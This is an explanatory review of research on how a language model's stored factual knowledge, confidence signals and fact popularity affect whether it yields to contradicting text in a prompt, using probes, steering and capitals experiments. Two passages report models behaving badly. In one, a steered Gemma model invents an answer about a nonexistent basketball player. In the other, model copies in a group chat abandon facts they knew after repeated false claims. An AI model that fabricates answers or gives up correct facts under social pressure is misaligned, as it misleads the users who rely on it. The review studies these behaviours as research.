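# How a language model's internal confidence in what it knows affects its resistance to contradicting text

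## Stored knowledge, supplied text and the meaning of confidence

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, and it learns facts in the process. A capable model will answer Warsaw when asked for the capital of Poland. But the user may put a false passage before the question, such as "The capital of Poland is London." The model's reply can then give either the answer it learned in training or the one in the text, but not both.

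Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) illustrates the term with a nearly identical sentence about London and France. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used the Polish version and nearly 63,000 prompts like it. They made the prompts by pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others.

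A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without supporting text in the prompt. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the Polish case, Warsaw is the stored answer and London is the supplied one, so the model resists the text if it answers Warsaw and yields if it answers London. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes this conflict between text and memory from a conflict within memory, which arises when the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact. A conflict within memory may make the model unsure of its answer even before it is given a passage.

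People want a model to yield when the passage corrects something out of date, and to resist when someone has planted a falsehood in it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) found that models tend to resist more on entities that appeared often in training. There are three main explanations. A model may carry an internal estimate of how well it knows a fact, and rely on the text when that estimate is low. The learned answer and the passage's answer may simply compete, so that a firmly learned "Warsaw" outscores the passage's "London" with no estimate involved. Or the instructions and the framing of the passage may largely settle the outcome. All three explanations need a clear account of what confidence is and where in the model it might be found.

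### How a transformer arrives at Warsaw or London

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each one, called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. Each layer has many attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time and transform what its hidden state already contains.

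The model computes its answer to the Polish question at the last token of the prompt. An attention head at that position can copy "London" from the opening sentence. Another head can retrieve what earlier layers have gathered at the token "Poland", which may include Warsaw. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced this kind of recall in Google's Gemma 2 family of open models. Early heads collect the parts of an entity's name at the name's last token. Later heads extract the requested attribute and move it to the end of the prompt.

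Much of the earlier research located stored facts in the feed-forward layers. But Augenstein's group could remove most of the neurons (individual units) in these layers without changing the predictions much, and she suggests that attention weights may hold more of the knowledge than people had assumed. It is therefore safer to say that feed-forward layers help with recall than that one of them stores the fact about Warsaw.

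At the end, the model turns the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(Warsaw) = exp(z(Warsaw)) / Σ exp(z(t)),

where z is the logit and the sum runs over every token t. Only differences between logits matter. If Warsaw leads London by 2, it is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable. The final hidden state is a sum of what all the components added, so researchers can also work out how much each attention head contributed to the gap. Yu and colleagues did this for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, and found some heads that consistently raised the stored answer and others that raised the supplied one.

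### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the coming answer will be correct. Probes find correlations, and Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that probes return many false positives, because hidden states often correlate with a property that plays no part in producing the behaviour.

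The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which shows the answer that would rank first if processing stopped there. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses it to track certainty across the layers of GPT2-XL, an older model. A prediction formed early, and contradictory stored knowledge had a visible effect only in about the last eight layers. The contradictions came from the training data, and the prompt contained no opposing passage.

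Ablation means switching a component off, or fixing it at its average value, and measuring what changes. It can understate a component's importance, since other attention heads sometimes compensate for a missing one. Steering means changing the hidden state x to x + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the strength, and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers often obtain the direction by averaging the hidden states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference.

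A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, tends to respond to one recognisable property, such as the name of a person the model has facts about. This response is again only a correlation, so researchers have to ablate or steer the feature to learn whether the model's output depends on it.

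### Six quantities that go by the name of confidence

Exposure in training is the number of times a fact or entity occurs in the training text. Du and colleagues counted how often an entity and its answer appear within 50 words of each other in the Pile, the public collection of text used to train the Pythia models. Because text counts are noisy, they also counted the entity's links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts. Exposure is a property of the data, so Poland has equal exposure in the Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters, which were trained on the same corpus, although the larger model can store far more. Exposure is therefore best treated as an estimate of knowledge strength, meaning how firmly training fixed a fact. The other five quantities are better treated as candidates for parametric confidence, meaning how sure the model is of its stored answer.

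Prior-answer probability is the probability the model gives to Warsaw when the prompt contains only the question. The raw figure can be far too high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to divide GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 before its probabilities roughly matched how often it was right.

Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, describes the whole distribution of answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If a stored answer has a probability of one half, the other half may belong to a single alternative or be split evenly among fifty. The prior-answer probability is the same in both cases, but the entropy is much higher with fifty alternatives.

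Agreement across repeated samples is what a researcher gets by asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counting how often the answers match. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group the samples by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. Their worked example concerns France, but the figures carry over to Poland. Suppose two models answer the question with no passage supplied:

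| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Probability 0.4 | Kraków | It's Warsaw |
| Probability 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Both models give the bare word "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5 and have an entropy of 0.94 over wordings. But nine in ten of Model B's samples mean Warsaw, compared with five in ten of Model A's. If Model B then resisted the false sentence more often, a researcher who had recorded only the entropy over wordings would conclude that the difference was unrelated to confidence. Many studies avoid part of this problem by looking only at the first token of the answer. Du and colleagues point out that this creates another problem when the stored and supplied answers begin with the same token.

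Confidence stated in words is the model's own report of how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each of four models a multiple-choice question and the answer it had just given, then asked it to rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings correlated only weakly with the models' output probabilities, with coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.4.

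The remaining candidate is a signal in the hidden states. In Gemma 3 27B, the same researchers trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer. The probes accounted for 58% of the variation in output confidence and 39% of the variation in the verbal ratings. The figure for output confidence is expected, because the model computes its output probabilities at that position, once the remaining layers have run. But the model produced the verbal ratings in a separate pass, and the hidden state still predicted them well beyond what output confidence could explain. This suggests that the hidden state holds more than one kind of information about certainty, so two studies of the model's confidence may have measured different things.

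### Familiarity with Poland and knowledge of its capital

A model can encounter an entity thousands of times in training and still lack a given fact about it. Poland and Warsaw often appear together in training text, but the mayor of a small Polish town seldom appears. A signal that reflects only how familiar Poland is would be the same for questions about the capital and the mayor, even though the model's stored knowledge of the two facts would differ sharply.

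Ferrando and colleagues found features of the first sort. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. One feature responded to known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another to unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". A player could be labelled as known even if the model got his birthplace wrong. To detect errors on particular questions, the researchers had to search again, at a token just before the answer. They found a different feature that separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

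A model's hidden states readily show whether a name is familiar to it. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) trained probes to tell real names from invented ones that occur almost nowhere in the Pile, and the probes reached an AUROC of over 0.9 in Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters. The models made little use of this difference, and still strongly preferred a specific birthplace to a safe phrase such as "his hometown" when given an invented person. Pythia models have not been trained in when to decline a question, but Gemma 2's chat version has. Ferrando and colleagues caused refusals in that version by steering with the unknown-entity feature, which they had found in the base model. Whether a familiarity signal affects behaviour may therefore depend on how developers trained the model after pretraining.

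### Four tests for a mediating signal

Mediation means that one variable affects another through a third. The claim here is that knowledge strength affects yielding through an internal signal. On this account, extensive training on Poland raises the signal, and the raised signal makes the model keep answering Warsaw. Alternatively, the training might raise the signal and also make the model keep answering Warsaw by a separate route. The signal would then predict resistance without contributing to it.

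Mueller and colleagues give the standard measure, the indirect effect. Take an input x, an output measure m and a candidate mediator z. Run the model normally, so that z has its natural value z₁, then run it again with z set by hand to some other value z₂:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

In the Polish case x is the prompt with the false sentence, m could be the probability of Warsaw, and z₂ could be the value that the signal takes for a country the model barely knows. The "do" marks an intervention by the researcher. A signal that mediates between knowledge strength and yielding has to pass four tests:

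1. It varies with knowledge strength, so that it differs between Poland and a country that training text seldom mentions.
2. Measured without the contradicting text, it predicts whether the model will yield once the text is there.
3. It still predicts yielding among facts with the same popularity and the same prior-answer probability.
4. Changing the signal, and nothing else, changes how often the model yields.

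A confidence reading taken after the model has processed "London" may already reflect the outcome, so the timing of the measurement matters. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to decline any question on which its confidence fell below a set threshold. Confidence read from that same prompt determined almost completely whether the model declined, and the threshold added little, which means that the reading already reflected the decision. Confidence read from an earlier prompt without the instruction behaved like a separate input. In the Polish prompt, a reading at the first "Poland" avoids this problem, because attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones and the "London" that follows cannot affect the hidden state there.

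Yielding also needs to be measured separately from confidence. Du and colleagues' susceptibility score measures how much a range of passages changes a model's answers about an entity, and it can never exceed the entropy of those answers. An entity with low answer entropy therefore always gets a low score, so part of any correlation between confidence and susceptibility follows from the definition. Counting how often the model switches from Warsaw to London avoids this.

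Holding popularity and prior-answer probability fixed is the most demanding statistical requirement. Popular facts share many properties besides being firmly stored, and a signal may only reflect how high the logit for Warsaw is, in which case direct competition between the answers explains the behaviour just as well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much such a control can remove. Once question difficulty was included, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions, although they could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question. The control will also exclude an early signal that is a real cause of the behaviour but works entirely by raising the score of Warsaw. Such a signal would be part of the competition between the answers and would not support a separate estimate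 of knowledge.

Interventions raise a similar difficulty because it is hard to change only one thing. When Ferrando and colleagues steered with the unknown-entity feature, the heads that extract attributes paid less attention to the entity. Similar steering on the Polish prompt could make the model answer London more often simply because it stopped the model from recalling Warsaw. A careful experiment would check that the model still answers Warsaw with about the same probability when steered without the false sentence. It would also compare the result with steering in random directions.

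The work of Kumaran and colleagues on declining to answer is a useful model for the whole sequence. Their systems answered 1,000 four-option questions, at first with no way out and later with a fifth option for declining. In GPT-4o, confidence from the first round predicted declining about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other controls did. In all four models, the verbal ratings still predicted declining after the researchers had accounted for output probability. Steering Gemma 3 27B between the strongest low-confidence and high-confidence settings moved the rate of declining from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers then divided the total effect c into parts,

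c = c′ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂,

where a₁b₁ runs through shifted confidence, a₂b₂ runs through a changed rule for turning confidence into a choice, and c′ is the remainder. Shifted confidence accounted for 67% of the effect and the changed rule for 26%.

The 67% is weaker evidence than it looks because the mediator partly overlaps with the outcome. The measure of shifted confidence subtracts the probability of the option to decline, and choosing that option is the outcome. The steering direction has the same problem, since the researchers built it from trials that differed in the gap between the best answer and the option to decline. Declining is also simpler than yielding. To decline, a model only has to withhold its answer, but to reply "London" it has to drop Warsaw and adopt a word from the prompt. A confidence signal could affect either of these steps without the other.

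## How well-known facts fare against contradicting text

Early experiments gave different results on how readily models yield to contradicting text. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name. They concluded that models relied too much on memorised information. Xie et al. (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, drew out a model's stored answer and then built a fluent passage supporting a different one, which the models usually accepted. According to Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, the seven models in the first study resisted about 47% of the time, while those in the second yielded about 96% of the time.

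The passages may explain much of the gap. If a researcher changes only one name in a paragraph about Warsaw, the other sentences still describe Warsaw, and the mismatch may make the false name less convincing. Jeripity Venkata argues for this explanation but did not test it. The two studies also used different models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) came closer to a test in *Memory vs. Context?*, where they gave 31 models a false claim either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. Every model yielded more often to the passage, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

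Even models that readily accept contradicting text sometimes resist it. Xie et al. found a strong confirmation bias when the supplied text partly agreed with the model's stored answer and partly contradicted it. But averages like this do not show which facts a model holds on to.

### Common countries and common cities

Because the Pile is public, Yu and colleagues could count how often each country and each capital appears in its 210 million documents, and how often the two appear in the same document. They sorted their prompts into ten equal groups, from the rarest names to the most common. China and Beijing were in the top group for appearing together, and Guinea-Bissau and Bissau were in the bottom one.

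Yu and colleagues found that the more commonly a country was mentioned, the more often the models gave the capital they had learned in training instead of the false one in the text. The models were also more likely to resist the text when it falsely named Beijing as a country's capital than when it named Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Both effects were clearest in the larger models.

The effect of the supplied city is hard to explain by how well a model knows Poland, because the stored fact about Poland is equally strong whichever false capital the sentence names. The model may link Beijing so firmly to China that a sentence naming it as Poland's capital conflicts with two stored facts. The result also fits poorly with the simplest version of competition between answers, in which a common city name might be expected to have an advantage over a rare one.

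Larger models resisted more often overall, up to the largest Pythia model Yu and colleagues tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. The increase began with the most common countries and spread to rarer ones as the models grew. One would expect this if small models have room for only the most repeated facts.

### Two scores for the effect of a passage

The capitals experiment covers one kind of fact and records only which city the model names. Du and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for many kinds of question and would register changes in the whole distribution of answers. Let q be a question about an entity, c a passage and a an answer. The persuasion score of the passage is

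ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)],

where the sum runs over all answers. The score is zero if the passage leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as the passage moves the distribution further. The susceptibility score of the entity, for that question, is the average persuasion score over all passages:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the answers when the passage is unknown, minus their average entropy once the passage is known. Both scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The baseline p(a | q) is an average over the passages, so it can differ from the distribution the model produces without a passage.

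To illustrate how the score works, suppose there are two equally likely passages about Poland, one naming Warsaw as the capital and the other naming London. Suppose there are also two passages about an invented country, one naming city A as the capital and the other naming city B.

| | Poland | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Answers after the first passage | Warsaw 1.0, London 0.0 | A 0.9, B 0.1 |
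| Answers after the second passage | Warsaw 0.8, London 0.2 | A 0.1, B 0.9 |
| Average of the two | Warsaw 0.9, London 0.1 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy for a known passage | 0.250 | 0.325 |
| Susceptibility in nats | 0.075 | 0.368 |

The invented country is about five times as susceptible as Poland. With two equally likely passages, the highest possible score is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which occurs when the passage completely determines the answer. A score can rise without changing the model's preferred answer. If the London passage lowered the probability of Warsaw to 0.6 instead of 0.8, Poland's score would more than double, to 0.164, but Warsaw would still be the most likely answer.

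Du and colleagues computed these scores for 122 relations, such as a country's official language, from YAGO, a public knowledge graph. For each relation they used 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 invented, and they wrote 600 passages. Some passages stated an answer plainly, some stated it emphatically and some denied it. They asked two open questions and two yes-or-no questions about each entity, and tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

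In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Du and colleagues suspect that the remaining relations included many real entities that the model hardly knew, and they found some evidence for this.

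They also compared susceptibility with how often an entity and its answer appear together in the Pile. The rank correlation was weak, at −0.23, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly opposite. Very common entities seldom had high susceptibility scores, while rare ones could have high or low scores.

These results are only indirect evidence about whether a model yields to contradicting text. Each entity appears in just six of the 600 passages for its relation, so a model's score for Poland depends partly on how much sentences about other countries disturb it. A firmly stored fact may well withstand such distraction better, but that doesn't show it would withstand a contradiction. Du and colleagues compared susceptibility with the share of conflicts in which the model kept its stored answer. For open questions, entities with a higher share mostly had lower susceptibility, as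 expected. For yes-or-no questions, the typical scores showed the opposite pattern, so the findings on open questions deserve more weight.

### Page views and yielding in five recent models

Jeripity Venkata's own experiment directly counts how often models yield, and it uses much newer models. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. The 450 questions come from PopQA, a public collection that includes many obscure entities. Most of the questions are about creative works, such as who directed a film. The study divides the questions into three equal tiers by the monthly Wikipedia page views of the entity in the question. The least popular tier runs from 27 to 373 views and the most popular from 2,893 to 492,490. The false answer is always another entity of a suitable type, such as the wrong director for a film.

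In one condition, the model read a single false sentence followed by the question. In another, it first answered the question without any passage. In the next message, it was told that a new source disagreed, shown the false sentence and asked the question again. The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave the false sentence's answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, least popular | Sentence alone, most popular | After own answer, least popular | After own answer, middle tier | After own answer, most popular |
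|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |

When given only the contradicting sentence, four of the five models yielded almost every time, however popular the entity was. Only Llama resisted noticeably more often for popular entities. Once the models had stated their own answers, popularity made a large difference to how often they resisted, except in Gemini. Gemini's difference was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis treated evasive replies differently.

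Percentage points understate a drop that starts near 100%. Claude yielded on 95.3% of questions about the least popular entities, which is odds of about 20 to 1 (0.953 / 0.047). For the most popular entities, it still yielded on most questions, at a rate of 71.7%. Those odds are about 2.5 to 1, an eighth as high. Llama's rate fell by more percentage points than Claude's, 30.8 against 23.6, but its odds fell by a smaller factor, from about 5.5 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1.

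A regression on the individual questions gave similar results. For each roughly 2.7-fold increase in page views, the odds of yielding fell by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Jeripity Venkata also tested whether the number of edits to an entity's Wikidata record, a rough sign of how settled its facts are, could explain the pattern, but the edit count had no predictive value once the analysis included popularity. However, most of the questions concern facts that never change, and DynamicQA, a collection that includes changing facts, gave a different result.

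The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate of yielding on the most popular questions, but the results table and the description of the results elsewhere in the paper assign that figure to the least popular questions and give 71.0% for the most popular. The table is more reliable. DeepSeek kept its own answer less often than its low rates of yielding suggest, because a quarter of its replies in the second condition gave neither its own answer nor the supplied one, and the table counts these as not yielding.

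It is unclear why the earlier answer makes such a difference. Jeripity Venkata suggests that it brings the stored knowledge into open competition with the text. But the model can copy its earlier answer from the prompt as well as recall it. The prompt also warns the model that a new source disagrees, which the other condition did not do. In a third version, a single message quoted the model's earlier answer back to it. GPT-5.5 then yielded to the text 99.3% of the time in the least popular tier and 98.7% in the most popular, so mentioning the answer was not enough. Because this version also lacked the warning, the study cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of an earlier turn.

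The gradient may also arise because the models knew more of the popular facts. Without any passage, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they did not know the correct answer to begin with. Suppose Claude follows the contradicting passage on every fact it does not know and on two thirds of the facts it does know, regardless of popularity. If it knows 15% of the least popular facts and 85% of the most popular, it will follow the passage on 95% of the first group and 72% of the second. These rates almost exactly match the measured ones, even though popularity in this example has no effect on how often Claude abandons a fact it knows. The 15% and 85% are invented, but they are compatible with Claude's overall accuracy of 52%.

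A comparison limited to questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand would settle the matter. Jeripity Venkata reports something close to this for the single-message version. Llama yielded on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right, a large difference. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini yielded more than 93% of the time in both groups, so the comparison reveals little about them.

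### Where the frequency effect disappears

Fouilhé and colleagues examined this problem more closely by repeating the capitals experiment with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They tested Pythia, GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. Most of these models' training data is private, so they estimated each country's frequency in it from how often the country's name occurs in a general sample of web pages, Wikipedia and news.

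When the prompt contained no false statement, GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the authors in a set of questions about books. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, the prompt is not overriding a stored answer. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals, so their behaviour under contradiction mostly reflects a real conflict between stored knowledge and the prompt.

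Fouilhé and colleagues counted a model as supporting the frequency effect if it met two conditions. The rank correlation between a country's frequency and the model's resistance had to be at least 0.3, and the model's resistance rate had to be at least five percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Of the 31 models, 17 met both conditions, seven others leaned the same way, six showed little or no trend, and one leaned slightly the other way. The table gives the resistance rate, in percent, for some of the most informative cases.

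| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Fifth tenth | Most common tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 10.9 | 37.7 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0 | 5.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3 | 31.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4 | 12.6 | 9.3 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6 | 98.0 | 93.4 |

Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gradient in Pythia-12b. The model couldn't recall at most 15% of the capitals, and these probably belonged mostly to the rarest countries. Yet resistance kept rising through the upper half of the range, where the model presumably knew nearly all the answers. The capitals result is therefore better evidence than the PopQA result is that models resist contradicting text more when they know a fact well.

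The flat results need different interpretations. Qwen3-14B resisted so rarely that its rates could hardly differ between countries. Changing how the question began made it resist 95% of the time, so its low rate does not show that it lacked the facts. Ministral-3 Instruct 14B was near the upper limit, resisting about 80% of the time or more in every group except the rarest, where frequency still mattered. Qwen3-Base-14B is the clearest exception, because its rates showed no upward trend even though they were well away from both limits.

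Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations for the Qwen3 results. Qwen3's developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so even rarely mentioned countries may appear often enough for the model to store their capitals firmly. Frequency would then no longer separate strong facts from weak ones. The other explanation is that a general word count is a poor guide to what Qwen3's private training data contained.

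The second explanation doesn't fit the differences within the Qwen3 family well. In the smaller base models, reportedly trained on the same amount of text, resistance rises clearly with the same word counts, from 2.0% to 65.9% in Qwen3-Base-4B. A poor estimate of frequency should have blurred this pattern at every size. The first explanation fits better, since a larger model can store more of the rare facts it encounters. But it explains only why the larger model shows no such rise. If Qwen3-14B stores nearly every capital firmly, something other than knowledge strength must explain why contradicting text overrides nearly all of them when the prompt takes this form.

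In the new results, larger models also tended to resist more across all the models and types of fact, but the Pythia models did not follow this pattern consistently. Averaged over ten groups of capitals prompts, Pythia-2.8b resisted on about 64%, compared with about 34% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 44% for the 12-billion-parameter one. Pythia-2.8b was the largest Pythia model in the original study, so the steady rise that Yu and colleagues saw would have looked less steady if they had included the next two.

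### Familiar names and errors that repeat neither answer

All these experiments treat the outcome mainly as a choice between two answers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) show that familiarity also affects how well a model works with a passage. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of each text, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning needed for each question the same.

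In a fully invented text, the model has no stored facts about the entities that could contradict what it reads. Yet on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did worse on these versions, losing between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, lost 7.8. This suggests that stored answers are not the main obstacle to using a passage, because if they were, models should do at least as well on the invented versions.

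Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented texts matched the original fact, so the models were not simply reciting what they remembered from the original articles. Familiar names seem to help a model follow the text, though Tighidet and colleagues did not identify how. When a text contradicts what a model knows, a famous entity could therefore make the stored answer harder to displace but also make the contradicting passage easier to understand.

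The researchers also replaced only some of the entities, so that the texts made false claims about real people and places. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. They attribute the dip to conflict between the text and the models' stored knowledge of the remaining real entities. An experiment that counts only answers from the model's memory and answers from the text would miss part of this drop, because the conflict can also make a model fail to follow the question and give a third answer.

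### Models that know equally much but resist differently

It is tempting to conclude that a more knowledgeable model will be harder to mislead. The gradient within a model does not imply this. A simple way to write the relationship is

ln [P(yield) / P(resist)] = α − βs,

where s is the knowledge strength of a fact, β is how much each unit of strength lowers the log odds of yielding, and α is the model's general readiness to yield. If β is positive, a model yields less on the facts it knows better. But a model with a high α may give up its best-known facts more readily than another model gives up its weakest ones.

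In Jeripity Venkata's study, Gemini and Llama had similar accuracy without a passage, at 46% and 49%. After stating their own answers, Gemini yielded to the contradicting passage on 96.0% of the questions and Llama on 72.5%. Gemini gave up its answers about the most popular entities more often (94.5%) than Llama gave up its answers about the least popular (84.6%). An entity's popularity would therefore be of little use for comparing how readily the two models yield.

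Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found an even larger difference under social pressure. They put ten copies of a model in a group chat to discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In the most hostile version, they instructed three copies to keep arguing for the same false answer. After every round, they privately asked each of the other seven for its answer. This comparison used 40 facts from CounterFact, a public dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives.

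Tencent's HY3-Preview and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both knew 85% of these facts before the discussion. By the end, HY3-Preview's copies had switched to the false answer on 25% of the facts they had known, and GPT-OSS-120B's copies on 80%. The researchers also asked for each copy's own view, in case the private answers had only summarized what the group said. The six models in the study kept 86.4% of their false answers, and GPT-OSS-120B changed very little.

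The length of the discussion also mattered. Across all three of the study's question sets, GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest share of false answers of the six models after the first round, at 23%, but the largest by the end, at 76%. A model's resistance to a single false sentence may therefore not predict its resistance to repeated pressure from several speakers.

Huang and colleagues say the comparison shows only that such a difference can exist, since six models are too few to establish a general rule. GPT-OSS-120B might also know as many facts as HY3-Preview but hold each of them less firmly, and a count of correct answers would not show this.

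Comparing two versions of one model reduces this problem, because both start from the same pretraining. Fouilhé and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 before and after Mistral trained it to follow instructions. The base version resisted on about 30% of the capitals prompts and the instruction-trained version on about 87%. Qwen3's post-training instead lowered resistance on capitals by 10 percentage points on average. Further training can also alter what a model recalls, so the comparison doesn't completely separate knowledge from readiness to yield. But a change of nearly 60 points is hard to attribute to better knowledge of capitals. It suggests that developers can greatly alter a model's general readiness to yield after it has learned most of its facts.

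## The view that an internal estimate of knowledge decides

A model might hold on to famous facts because it estimates how well it knows them. On this view, later layers use the model's estimate of how well it knows the capital of Poland, for example, to accept or reject a false sentence about it. The estimate has to be separate from the answer itself, so two facts could have equally probable stored answers and the model would still give up the one with the lower estimate more readily.

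Kumaran and colleagues describe declining to answer with a formula that can also express this view of yielding. If k is the estimate, T is a threshold and τ sets how gradual the change is around the threshold, then

P(yield) = σ((T − k)/τ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The log odds of yielding are then T/τ − k/τ, which has the same form as α − βs, the earlier line relating yielding to knowledge strength. A higher k makes a model resist more on the facts it knows well. Differences in T could explain why two models with similar knowledge, such as Gemini and Llama, yield at such different rates.

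But direct competition between the answers also produces an equation of this form. The log odds of London over Warsaw are the logit of London minus the logit of Warsaw, so a stronger stored answer, Warsaw, lowers them even if the model makes no estimate of what it knows. Behaviour alone will rarely show which account is correct, so the case for an estimate has to rest on evidence from inside the model.

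Few researchers defend the whole view. Ferrando and colleagues argue that models detect whether they can recall facts about an entity, and that this affects whether they decline a question. Kumaran's group argues that models compare their confidence with a threshold to decide whether to decline. In a companion study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) argue that the confidence a model states in words comes from an evaluation separate from producing the answer. None of the three studies tested a model with a passage that contradicted its stored answer. In the abstention study, Kumaran's group does cite correlational evidence that internal confidence predicts when a model changes its mind. The group also suggests that confidence may govern when a model backtracks or checks a step, but these decisions concern the model's own reasoning, not outside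 text.

### How researchers found the features for known and unknown names

Ferrando's group used Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2. For their known and unknown players, films, cities and songs, they counted how often each feature was active at the last token of the name, and took the difference:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active).

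A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two rates. For unknown-entity features, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They computed the score separately for the four kinds of entity and ranked each feature by its lowest score, so that a feature responding only to film titles would rank low. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile. The best features were in the middle layers. The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

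In the steering experiments on the chat version, the researchers added a feature's direction to the hidden states from the last token of the name to the end of the instruction. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction to the 2-billion-parameter model raised refusals to almost 100%. The researchers used ten randomly chosen features as a comparison. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the steered model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, after the unsteered model had declined to answer it.

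The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no component's output could have any part along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering that the model ordinarily depends on the direction, although removing it from every layer may also remove unrelated information that lies along it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

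When the question was "Are you sure you know" a given entity, steering shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" slightly in the expected direction, though Gemma 2 favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering changed attention more clearly, with the heads that extract attributes attending more to the name under the known-entity direction and less under the unknown-entity direction. A signal that turns recall up or down would affect whether the model yields to contradicting text by changing the strength of the stored answer, which is hard to distinguish from direct competition between that answer and the text.

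### What the features do at natural strength

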